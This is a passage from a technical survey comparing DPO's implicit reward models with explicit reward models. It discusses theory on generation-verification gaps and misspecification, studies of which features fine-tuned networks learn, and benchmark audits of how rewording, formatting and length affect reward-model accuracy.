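The proof constructs such a verifier from the reference model. It multiplies the probability of each correct answer by exp(δ/β), leaves the incorrect answers alone, then divides everything by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one. The implicit reward is then δ − β log Z for a correct answer and −β log Z for an incorrect one, a difference of exactly δ. Since Z is greater than one, the total probability of the correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β).

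Suppose the reference model answers correctly once in a million attempts. With δ equal to β, the factor is about 2.7, so the new language model is right fewer than three times in a million, even though it has perfect accuracy as a reward model. More generally, if the reference model's chance of success shrinks faster than any polynomial as the problems get longer, so does the new model's, because the two differ only by a constant factor.

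The factor matters when the margin is large, though. With δ equal to 20β, it is about 485 million, and the constructed language model writes a correct answer 99.8% of the time. No other construction avoids this, because a margin of δ over every incorrect answer multiplies the odds of writing a correct one by at least exp(δ/β). An implicit reward model that separates all correct answers from all incorrect ones by a wide margin must therefore be able to write correct answers. But accuracy requires only a positive margin, and only over the incorrect answers that appear in the test.

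Razin and colleagues also tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy because it only requires looking up whether each step follows an existing connection. Finding a route is hard in general, and no known method does it in time that grows only polynomially with the number of points.

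They generated 1,000 training and 200 test networks of ten points, each with at least one Hamiltonian cycle. The chosen answer listed the points in an order that formed a cycle, and the rejected answer listed them in an order that didn't. They trained both forms from Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters:

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
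| Test accuracy | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles written | not applicable | 0 |

The difference in test accuracy is fewer than three pairs out of 200, so it is best treated as a tie. For the last row, the researchers sampled one answer from the implicit model for every training and test network. With a success rate of even 1%, the model would almost certainly have produced a correct cycle in 1,200 attempts. Networks of eight and twelve points gave similar results, as did other learning rates and values of β.

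The experiment is needed because the theorem proves only that a suitable language model exists, and that model might be very hard to learn. Its probability for each token would have to reflect how likely the rest of the answer is to turn out correct. Swamy and colleagues' argument is about this difficulty, so an existence proof alone can't refute it. But in the experiment, ordinary training on 1,000 examples produced an accurate checker.

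The task may suit the implicit form unusually well. An order is wrong if one of its steps joins two unconnected points, and a language model can lower the probability of the exact token where this happens. Mistakes in a summary or a long argument are often harder to locate. The experiment disproves the general claim that an implicit reward model must learn to write before it can check, but it doesn't show that checking is equally easy for both forms in every task.

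Other results are even harder to reconcile with the generation-verification argument. The implicit form ranked only about 2% of the agree-or-disagree paraphrases correctly, although writing "certainly" is no harder than recognising it as agreement. Writing a correct program should be much harder than recognising one, yet the implicit form did better on code after training on either chat or mathematics. If the difficulty of writing caused the gap in accuracy, the implicit form should have struggled more with code than with paraphrases of "yes".

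### What remains of the argument for language models

A language model that ranks cycles almost perfectly but can't find one works well as a reward model but not as an assistant, which is what DPO is meant to produce. Razin and colleagues accept that generation-verification gaps may help explain why DPO produces worse language models than RLHF, even though these gaps don't explain the difference in reward accuracy.

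Swamy and colleagues have direct evidence about the language models. They trained Pythia-1.4B to write summaries with DPO, and the judge, GPT-4o, preferred its summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time. A second pass over the same comparisons raised this to 52.2%. They also tried online DPO, which trains on new answers from the language model. For each post, the language model wrote 25 summaries, an explicit reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained on that pair. Online DPO raised the win rate from 49.7% to 59.3%, although the explicit reward model had learned from the same human comparisons as the first round of DPO.

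A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* adds two tasks in which writing a summary should be barely harder than checking one. The first asks for two-word summaries, and online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The second scores a summary by its overlap with a hidden human-written one, using ROUGE-L, which counts the words that appear in the same order in both. A perfect checker would need to know the hidden summary, and could then write a perfect answer by copying it. The average score was 0.354 after ordinary DPO and 0.352 after online DPO.

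Both results match the prediction that a separate reward model loses its advantage when the generation-verification gap disappears. But Razin and colleagues suggest that reliance on wording could also make DPO's language models worse, and the ROUGE-L result fits that explanation too. When the true reward depends on exact words, a reward model that learns about exact words has no obvious disadvantage. The two-word result is harder to explain this way, since unfamiliar wording can also be a problem in short answers. Perhaps two-word summaries reuse the same words so often that it rarely matters. The generation-verification argument therefore remains a serious explanation for differences between language models, even though it fails as a general explanation for differences in reward accuracy.

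### Unfinished answers and the reference model

Unlike the explicit form, the implicit form uses a hidden representation before every token, when the meaning of the text may still be undecided. After "The treatment is", for example, the next word could be "safe" or "dangerous". If these representations of incomplete text make the implicit form less accurate, they should do the same to an explicit reward model that has to use them.

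Razin and colleagues trained an explicit reward model on the average of the hidden representations at all positions in the answer. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on UltraFeedback with three random seeds. Like the ordinary explicit form, the averaged version was more robust than the implicit form to changes in wording but had no general advantage over it when the kind of task changed.

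Averaging the representations doesn't exactly reproduce the implicit form's inputs, because the averaged representations come after each token, while the implicit form uses the one just before it. Razin and colleagues also leave open whether representations of an unfinished answer may matter when the last token can reverse the whole answer's meaning. But most answers in a chat dataset don't depend on such a reversal, so this is unlikely to explain the average gap.

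They tested the effect of the reference model by removing it, so that the reward became log π(y|x). One reason to expect little effect is that the reference model doesn't change during training, so its score has no gradient and doesn't alter how a given step spreads from one answer to another. But removing it does change the rewards at the start of training. Every pair normally starts with a tie, but without a reference model it starts with whatever preference the language model already has. Pairs the model already ranks correctly then get smaller updates, and pairs it ranks wrongly get larger ones.

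The implicit form without a reference model was still less robust to rewording than either explicit version, and still did as well or better when the task changed. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments with summaries, removing the reference model improved the implicit form's predictions, but the explicit form's were still better. Subtracting a reference score may therefore explain part of the gap in some settings, but not all of it.

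Poorly chosen training settings could also explain the gap, so Razin and colleagues varied the learning rate and β for the same language model. The pattern stayed the same. None of these changes removes the softmax over the vocabulary, with its separate row of weights for each token. According to the one-step analysis, this part of the implicit form causes the gap.

### When no setting of the weights gives the true reward

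The derivation of DPO assumes that the language model can assign any probabilities to answers, but a real model can't, because it has far fewer weights than there are possible answers. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies what happens when no setting of the weights produces the true reward, which statisticians call misspecification.

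Imagine listing the reward of every possible answer to every prompt. The list is one point in a space with as many dimensions as there are answers. As the language model's weights vary, its implicit rewards trace out a surface with many fewer dimensions. Gopalan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons, DPO finds the point on this surface that minimises

sum over pairs of n · KL(true preference probability, model's preference probability)

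where n is the number of times the dataset compares that pair. DPO thus projects the true reward onto the surface, and pairs that people compared more often have more influence on where it lands. If the true reward lies on the surface, all pairs can fit perfectly and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, the counts decide which pairs fit well and which don't.

Their example has one prompt and three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The language model has a single weight θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so it gives each answer a probability of one third. Writing t for βθ, the implicit form can express only these reward differences:

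| Pair | True difference | Difference in the implicit form |
|---|---|---|
| A minus C | 1 | t |
| B minus C | 2 | −t |
| B minus A | 1 | −2t |

Fitting the first row requires t = 1, the second t = −2, and the third t = −0.5. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. DPO then sets t close to 1, which gets that pair right and reverses the other two. With β = 1, the probability of A rises to 67%, and the probability of B, the best answer, falls to 9%. The average true reward falls from 2 to about 1.85, so the language model is worse than before training.

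If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, the best value of t is about −0.43. B then ranks first, but C, the worst answer, still ranks above A. If more than about 65% of the comparisons are between A and C, and the other two pairs split the rest evenly, B falls from first place to last. The true reward stays the same throughout, and every comparison follows it according to the Bradley-Terry rule.

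RLHF can do better here with the same one-weight language model. An explicit reward model that can express the rewards 2, 3 and 1 learns them regardless of which pairs are most common, as long as the comparisons connect all three answers. Reinforcement learning then finds the best available θ, which is about −1 when β = 1. This value gives B a probability of about two thirds and raises the average reward to about 2.4.

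Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modified method that adds adjustable terms to the loss to compensate for misspecification. Their general analysis approximates the curved surface by a flat one near the reference model, which is accurate when β is large and the language model can't move far. Razin and colleagues used a β of only 0.01, so this approximation may not describe their experiments well. The explicit form also has a limited number of weights, so misspecification would explain the gap in accuracy only if the implicit form were further from the true reward than an explicit form built on the same network.

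### When DPO should win

Shi and colleagues cover both kinds of limitation. They assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and they judge a language model by its average true reward minus the usual KL penalty. The result depends on whether the explicit reward model can express the true reward and whether the language model can express the optimal probabilities:

| | Explicit reward model can express the true reward | Explicit reward model can't express it |
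|---|---|---|
| Language model can express the optimum | RLHF and DPO tie, and both are optimal | DPO is optimal, and RLHF may be worse |
| Language model can't express the optimum | RLHF is the best possible, and DPO may be worse | Either may win |

Gopalan and colleagues' example belongs in the bottom-left cell. The explicit form can represent the three rewards, but the language model can't represent the ideal probabilities. Shi and colleagues prove that collecting new comparisons during training doesn't always help in this case, even with a sampling method designed to make online DPO approximate the true objective.

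DPO has the advantage when the reward model is the weaker part. A reward model that is too simple loses information about people's preferences that reinforcement learning can't recover. DPO avoids this loss by fitting the language model to the preferences directly. Shi and colleagues mention InstructGPT, whose reward model was far smaller than its largest language model, but that doesn't prove the reward model was too weak.

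When both parts fall short, whether RLHF or DPO does better depends on how good their imperfect rewards are. If both forms can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, as in Swamy and colleagues' theorem. Online DPO can then beat both. In Shi and colleagues' analysis, the new comparisons follow the true preferences instead of a learned reward, so online DPO gets information the other two methods lack.

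The condition that Yang and colleagues set for DPO and RLHF to be equivalent can fail even if the language model can express any probabilities. The optimal language model favours the chosen answer y⁺ over the rejected answer y⁻ only if

log[π_ref(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] > −[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]/β

Suppose the chosen answer's true reward is 0.5 higher than the rejected answer's, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy then multiplies the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by e⁵, or about 148. If the reference model assigns the rejected answer 1,000 times the probability of the chosen one, the optimal policy still assigns it nearly seven times the probability.

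Yang and colleagues point out that DPO's updates weaken as a language model improves on its reference, so training may stall while the rejected answer is still more likely. But the rejected answer is also more likely at RLHF's optimum in this case. The DPO loss is smallest at the same optimum, given unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry rule and a language model that can express any probabilities. The rejected answer being more likely also can't explain lower reward accuracy, because the implicit reward measures the change from the reference model. In the example, the chosen answer still gets the higher reward.

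### Telling representation apart from selection

Misspecification limits what a reward model's form can represent, while implicit bias affects which weights training selects when suitable ones exist. Either can make the model misrank the same test pair, so accuracy on unseen data can't distinguish them.

In Razin and colleagues' main experiments, the average training loss was below 0.04 for chat and 0.005 for mathematics, with similar values for both forms. In the three-answer example, no value of t ranks all three pairs correctly, so a dataset that included them all would leave a substantial loss. There was no such conflict among the training pairs for the real implicit models. But there may have been no setting of their weights that ranked all the training and test pairs correctly together.

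The theorem about unseen tokens rules this explanation out in its simplified setting when suitable test pairs don't contradict one another. The failure there comes entirely from selection, because gradient descent never changes the weights for the missing tokens. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment shows that the implicit form can represent and learn an accurate checker in at least one task with long answers.

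The amount of training data also helps tell the explanations apart, because a gap caused by unfamiliar wording should shrink as the training set grows, while one caused by misspecification can remain even with unlimited comparisons. Lin and colleagues found a much smaller gap on UltraFeedback with far more training pairs, which favours selection, although their experiments also differed from Razin and colleagues' in other ways.

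A more direct test would take the paraphrased pairs that an implicit reward model ranks incorrectly and add them to its training set. If the model then ranked both the original and the paraphrased pairs correctly, that would mean its form could represent the right ranking all along and the original training had selected a different one. If it couldn't fit both sets even after long training at several learning rates, misspecification would become much more plausible. Razin and colleagues don't report such a test.

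## When does training favour meaning over wording?

An explicit reward model handles reworded answers well only if meaning is easier to use than wording in the vector it computes the reward from. That vector contains both, and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't favour either. Most of the evidence about which feature a model learns to use comes from text and image classifiers, but it is relevant because they, like explicit reward models, add a small new layer to a pretrained network.

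### One vector for the whole answer

Paraphrases with nearly the same vector get nearly the same explicit reward. But the reward is robust to rewording only to the extent that the network has already left wording out of the vector.

A classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, also applies a trained layer to a single vector, but it can still learn to rely on wording instead of meaning. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by McCoy and colleagues in which such a classifier had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The classifier predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. In its training data, 90% of the pairs with this kind of overlap did have the label "entailment". The classifier learned to rely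 on shared words even though it could have used the meaning, since other researchers recovered who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy.

### What pretraining places close together

Language models learn their representations by predicting tokens, a task that doesn't refer to meaning. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how these representations still come to reflect meaning. If a model predicts tokens accurately, the rows of its unembedding matrix are close together for tokens that occur in similar contexts and far apart for tokens that don't. According to the distributional hypothesis in linguistics, words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, so these distances partly reflect similarity in meaning.

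The guarantee is much stronger for common words than for rare ones. It allows a mismatch of up to √(ε/p), where ε is the model's average prediction error and p is the frequency of the rarer token. Differences between contexts range from 0 to 1. For a word that makes up one token in 10,000, an error of 0.0001 already allows a mismatch of 1, so the theorem doesn't constrain that word at all. Wang also ran a simulation with 16 groups of tokens, without giving the model the group labels. After training on next-token prediction alone, the distances between the groups had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts. The simulation used an artificial language, so the result illustrates the theorem but doesn't measure the geometry of a real language model.

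An explicit reward model uses the final hidden vector instead of these rows. In Wang's framework, that vector acts as coordinates for the probabilities of the next token, so two answers likely to be followed by the same text should have similar coordinates. Agreement and disagreement are usually followed by different text, so separating them helps prediction. Wang shows that, under further conditions, the excess error of a linear classifier on such vectors has two parts, one inherited from pretraining and one due to the limited number of labelled examples. For an explicit reward model on a frozen network, more comparisons would reduce only the second part.

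Words that appear in similar contexts don't always have similar meanings, however. "Safe" and "dangerous" both fit after "The treatment is", and opposites often share most of their contexts. A geometry based on contexts may therefore place opposites close together, even when the preference depends on the difference between them. The vectors that Razin and colleagues examined did separate agreement from disagreement, but few preferences depend on such a simple distinction.

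### When the vector encodes the wrong distinction

Suppose that in every training pair the chosen answer is both more accurate and more formal than the rejected one. The network places the two answers a distance a apart in a direction that reflects accuracy, and a distance b apart in a perpendicular direction that reflects formality. The max-margin solution weights each direction in proportion to its distance. If the accurate answer in a new pair is the informal one, its lead, as a fraction of the lead in the training pairs, is

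(a² − b²)/(a² + b²)

With a = 2 and b = 1, this is +0.6, and the reward model ranks the new pair correctly. With a = 1 and b = 2, it is −0.6, and the ranking is wrong. In this example, the explicit form ranks the new pair by meaning only if the network separates the answers further by meaning than by style.

More training makes the second case worse, because u keeps getting longer. When the lead in the training pairs is 10, the accurate answer in the new pair is behind by 6, and the Bradley-Terry rule gives it a 0.25% chance of being preferred. In the setting of the theorem about unseen tokens, an implicit reward model would instead score the two answers equally.

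Training pairs whose chosen answer is accurate but informal can correct a reward model's reliance on formality. With such pairs in the data, the max-margin solution puts no weight on formality, however strongly the network encodes it. One pair is enough in theory, but training approaches this solution so slowly that the number of pairs matters in practice.

If a frozen network's vector leaves out a distinction, more comparisons can't teach the reward model to make it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One part comes from answers that share a representation and so must get the same reward. The other comes from disagreement among judges, whose combined choices can form a cycle. In the paper's example, two thirds of judges prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds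 prefer C to A. If the representation merges A and C, the model predicts an even split between them. If it separates all three answers, the model still can't fit the data, because no set of scores can reproduce a cycle.

A richer representation therefore reduces the first part of the loss but can increase the second. In experiments with ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of dimensions. Their analysis also covers DPO and is about disagreement between people, so it doesn't explain why the explicit form handles rewording better. But it shows that a representation can be too detailed as well as too coarse. For example, merging two paraphrases loses nothing if people judge them alike.

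### Easy features and reliable features

Lovering and colleagues tested whether the ease of extracting a feature predicts how much a model relies on it. They measured ease by training a classifier to detect the feature and adding up its loss over training, so a feature it learns quickly gets a low total.

They then built 20 sets of English sentences, each combining a grammatical rule with an accidental feature. One set used the rule that "ever" needs a negative context, and its grammatical sentences also contained a negation word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" follows the rule and contains a negation word. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" also contains a negation word but breaks the rule. The researchers fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and varied the share of training sentences that had only the accidental feature from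 zero to half.

The easier the rule was to extract relative to the accidental feature, the fewer of these counterexamples the models needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT) and −0.67 for T5. It was weakest, at −0.50, for GPT-2, which is the closest of these to today's chatbots. When the rule was easier to extract than the accidental feature, the models followed the rule even without counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues point out that this is a correlation. They didn't test whether making a feature easier to extract led the models to use it more.

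Networks can also rely more on an easier feature than on a more reliable one. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained small networks on strings of 32 bits. Half of the bits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can read, and the other half carried a harder one, which requires combining bits nonlinearly. The networks relied more on the easy feature when it matched the label 80% of the time and the harder one matched it 90% of the time. Preference data may resemble this experiment more than Lovering and colleagues' sentences, because no feature predicts noisy human choices perfectly.

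Hermann and Lampinen also trained image classifiers on pictures in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. The classifiers favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Before training, colour was also the easiest of the three for a linear classifier to read from the network, and texture was the hardest. Training sometimes made the neglected feature harder to read. Training a whole network can therefore weaken a useful feature when the labels can be predicted without it.

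Researchers call the preference for easy features simplicity bias. Hermann and Lampinen cite *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, by Shah and colleagues, for the observation that networks may prefer simple features, such as linear ones, even when more complex features are more reliable. But what counts as simple depends on where training starts. For a network with random weights, detecting one particular word is much simpler than detecting agreement with a statement. A well-trained language model may represent each of these as a single direction in its vector, and then simplicity bias no longer favours wording over meaning.

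Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured how much pretraining a model needs before it favours grammatical features over superficial ones. They trained 12 RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public RoBERTa model, which was trained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks in which two features predicted the label perfectly. One was grammatical, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other was superficial, such as whether the sentence contains "the". In the test sentences, the two features predicted opposite labels.

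Most of the models could learn either feature on its own. But only the 30-billion-word model showed a regular preference for the grammatical one, and even it often chose the superficial feature. The others needed counterexamples in their training data:

| Words in pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which the grammatical feature took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | above 1%, if at all |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
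| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |

The type of superficial feature mattered too. The models rarely relied on sentence length but strongly preferred capitalisation.

These tasks were about grammar, and a preference for meaning probably takes more pretraining. Warstadt and colleagues considered a task about meaning, spotting sentences that contain a pair of opposites such as "little" and "big". They dropped it because only the model pretrained on 30 billion words could learn it, even without a competing feature. Today's language models train on trillions of words, which may be enough, but an experiment on RoBERTa can't show whether it is.

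*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same bias in language models trained with reinforcement learning, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to fine-tuned classifiers. Training settings may also matter. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) links large learning rates to less reliance on misleading features. It also cites earlier findings that better features may never replace the easy ones learned at the start of training.

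### Training the head or the whole network

Training the whole network can still damage features that pretraining has made easy to use. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, adapted pretrained image networks either by training only the head, which is the new final layer, or by training everything. They used ten tests in which the new images differed from the training images, for example sketches instead of photographs. Training everything gave higher average accuracy than training only the head on familiar kinds of image (85% against 83%), but lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones (59% against 66%).

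Suppose a network computes v · (B₁x₁ + B₂x₂), where the pretrained weights B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and the new head v starts at zero. The correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, but x₂ is zero in all the training data. If only the head trains, v becomes 2 and the network is correct for all inputs. If B₁ and B₂ train too, in very small steps, v ends at about 1.25 and B₁ at about 1.60. Their product is 2, so the network fits the training data perfectly. But B₂ gets no gradient and stays at 1, so the network multiplies x₂ by 1.25 instead of 2.

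Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion, and they prove that it also occurs in larger linear networks that start with a random head. Stopping early doesn't prevent it. Training the head first and then the whole network does help, because a good head needs little further adjustment and the features beneath it barely move. In their experiments, this two-step method made the features move 10 to 100 times less. It was also more accurate than training everything from the start, by 10 percentage points on unfamiliar images and 1 point on familiar ones. Training everything did better than training the head alone when the pretrained features were weaker or the new images were very similar to the old ones.

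Correcting for misleading features doesn't always require retraining the whole network. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes work by Kirichenko and colleagues, who retrained only the last layer of image classifiers and reduced their reliance on backgrounds and textures. The misleading features stay in the vector that the last layer receives, but the retrained layer gives them less weight.

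An explicit reward model usually starts with a random head, so feature distortion should affect it too. An implicit reward model uses its pretrained unembedding matrix instead. Distortion therefore can't explain why the explicit model does better on reworded answers, but it might help explain why that model does worse when the kind of task changes.

### Keeping the text-generation loss

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tested these ideas on explicit reward models. Their method keeps the unembedding matrix next to the new reward head, so both read the same hidden representations. The training loss is

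(1 − α) · Bradley-Terry loss + α · text-generation loss

with α = 0.01 by default. In the version that worked best, the second term rewards the language model for giving the chosen answer a high probability. The layers beneath the two heads then have to remain useful for writing text while they learn to support the reward.

The researchers trained reward models from Gemma-2B on comparisons from a collection called Unified-Feedback. They tested them on two other datasets, HHH-Alignment (about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and MT-Bench (human choices between chatbot answers). The figures are accuracies in percent:

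| Training pairs | Test set | Frozen network | Trained network | Trained with text-generation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.8 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| 8,000 | MT-Bench | 67.6 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 68.2 | 69.1 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 69.5 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, training the network lowered accuracy on HHH-Alignment by 3.7 points compared with freezing it, but raised accuracy on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs by 3.9 points. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern with images. The pattern didn't appear on MT-Bench, and with more data the trained network did better on both tests. Razin and colleagues used at most 2,000 training pairs, so distortion may have affected their explicit models more than it would in a larger training run.

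The text-generation loss improved accuracy in every row. The gains on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs were smaller, between 1.1 and 2.9 points. Part of the improvement in the table could come from the reward head, which had an extra nonlinear layer in the new method but was linear in the ordinary trained models. But Yang and colleagues also tested their method with a linear head. For reward models built on Mistral-7B, it raised the average RewardBench score from 68.2% to 78.3% with 40,000 training pairs and from 76.3% to 79.5% with 400,000.

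It is less certain that the gain comes from preserving meaning. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench differ from the training data in both prompts and answers, so neither tests a change of wording alone. The extra loss might help simply by limiting how closely the model fits noisy labels. Averaging the scores of three ordinary reward models had a similar effect with 400,000 pairs, reaching 76.8% on HHH-Alignment and 73.7% on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs, however, it reached only 72.2% and 71.1%, well below the text-generation method.

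Yang and colleagues also tested whether any extra emphasis on the chosen answers would be enough. They replaced the text-generation loss with a term that raises the chosen answers' rewards, but this brought no improvement with 40,000 pairs. The type of text-generation loss also mattered at that size. The DPO loss, which trains the shared layers as part of an implicit reward model, gave 71.6% on HHH-Alignment, while the loss that only makes the chosen answers more probable gave 78.7%. With 400,000 pairs, the two were almost level.

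## How far do explicit reward models still rely on surface features?

Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of Razin and colleagues' explicit models by 6.5 points, but those models had trained on only 2,000 comparisons. Developers release explicit reward models trained on far more, and several groups have audited these by changing the wording or style of test answers.

### Rewriting the test pairs

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) rewrote pairs from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some rewrites add irrelevant text, such as a random Twitter handle. Others imitate natural variation, including paraphrases written by a language model and typos, and the rest target mathematics, code or safety. Wu and colleagues tested seven explicit reward models with 3 to 27 billion parameters and three generative ones, all among the best on RewardBench in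 December 2024.

The table gives the accuracy of three of these models before and after five of the rewrites:

| Rewrite | Skywork-Reward 8B (explicit) | InternLM2 20B (explicit) | Skywork-Critic 70B (generative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter handle added | 92% → 90% | 89% → 88% | 93% → 93% |
| Prompt and answers paraphrased | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
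| Formats of mathematics answers swapped | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| Misleading comments added to code | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

The lookalike letters come from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "е" in place of a Latin "e". A person sees the same text, but the network receives different tokens. Paraphrasing is closer to what happens in practice, and it lowers the accuracy of the two explicit models in the table by 16 and 8 points. Part of that drop may come from overfitting to RewardBench. If developers chose their data and settings to score well on it, the original accuracy was too high, and any change to the test would lower it.

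RewardBench's mathematics pairs are flawed because every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every faulty one puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's accuracy by 22 points, so this model had relied partly on the box. The formatting may also have helped Razin and colleagues' explicit models reach their near-perfect score on these pairs.

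The misleading comments put "bad" after every line of the correct program and "good" after every line of the faulty one. Reward models that ignored meaning would not be misled by this. When Wu and colleagues put "bad" in both programs, six of the seven explicit models still ranked at least 88% of the pairs correctly. The misleading comments therefore lowered accuracy because they seemed to label one program as better. The models failed to check a claim against the code, which is different from failing to recognise a paraphrase.

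### A small error in an attractive answer

RM-Bench, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues whose wrong answers contain subtle errors, also measures how much style influences reward models. Every answer has three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. In the chat section, the correct answers average 40 tokens in the concise version and 423 in the Markdown version.

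Three versions of the correct answer and three of the wrong one give nine pairings per prompt. Liu and colleagues call a pairing easy if the correct answer has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. These are the accuracies for five of the nearly 40 reward models they tested:

| Reward model | Form | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
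| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | explicit | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | explicit | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | explicit | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Tülu-2-DPO-13B | implicit | 86.9% | 66.7% | 37.7% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | implicit | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest average accuracy, but it did slightly worse than guessing on the hard pairings. Its accuracy fell to 28.4% on hard mathematics pairings and 30.7% on hard code pairings, so it usually scored the wrong answer higher when that answer was longer or better formatted. The two implicit models are also influenced by surface features. One favours elaborate answers even more strongly than Skywork does, while the other favours plain ones.

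Weak sensitivity to content makes the style problem worse. For a question about Schrödinger's cat, an explicit reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and a copy with one wrong term 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong copy raised its score to 4.66. The clause added only 0.19, but that outweighed the 0.01 penalty for the error. When the penalty is this small, even a mild preference for longer answers can determine which answer scores higher.

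### Losing confidence without changing the ranking

A rewrite can shrink a reward model's margin without reversing its choice, and accuracy doesn't register this. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, therefore measured confidence, the probability that the Bradley-Terry rule gives to the correct answer. For each pair, they subtracted the confidence after a rewrite from the confidence before it. Their effect size is

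d = (average loss of confidence) / (standard deviation of the losses)

If a rewrite lowers confidence by 4 percentage points on average, and the standard deviation of the drops is 10 points, d is 0.4. This ratio measures how consistent the drop in confidence is, and it can't be converted into a drop in accuracy.

One audit tested 26 reward models, 21 of them explicit, with five changes to the prompt and five to the answers. The prompt changes included typos, irrelevant web links and extra spaces around punctuation. The answer changes were synonyms, greater length, Markdown formatting, translation, and translation combined with length and formatting.

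On the chat pairs from RM-Bench, replacing key words with synonyms significantly reduced the confidence of 17 of the 21 explicit models, with effect sizes of up to 0.45. Translation did so for 18, with effect sizes of up to 0.74. Zang and colleagues suggest that the reward models may rely more on matching words than on understanding meaning. This is plausible, but the correct and wrong answers may differ in a single technical term, and a loose synonym for that term could blur the distinction the reward model has to make.

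Greater length significantly hurt only two of the explicit models, and Markdown formatting hurt six. These results can be reconciled with the large style effects in RM-Bench because Zang and colleagues changed both answers in a pair in the same way, so a preference for long answers favoured neither. That preference causes errors when the wrong answer is the longer one, as in RM-Bench's hard pairings.

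The models lost much less confidence on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. Zang and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness in objective domains, but many models may have had little justified confidence in those domains to begin with. The best models in RM-Bench averaged only about 60% on mathematics and 55% on code.

### Length, from reward to penalty

Length bias is the best-documented surface preference. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained explicit reward models on three datasets. The correlation between reward and length was 0.72 for answers to general questions, 0.55 for answers from the technical site Stack Exchange, and 0.67 for artificially generated dialogues.

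All three datasets had slightly more pairs in which the longer answer won. Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. The correlation between reward and length fell to −0.13 for the general questions and −0.09 for Stack Exchange, but only to 0.62 for the dialogues. Accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6% on the general questions and from 70% to 61.9% on Stack Exchange. Balancing discards pairs, which may explain part of the loss. The rest would mean that the reward models had relied heavily on length to predict preferences, or that longer answers really do tend to be better in these datasets.

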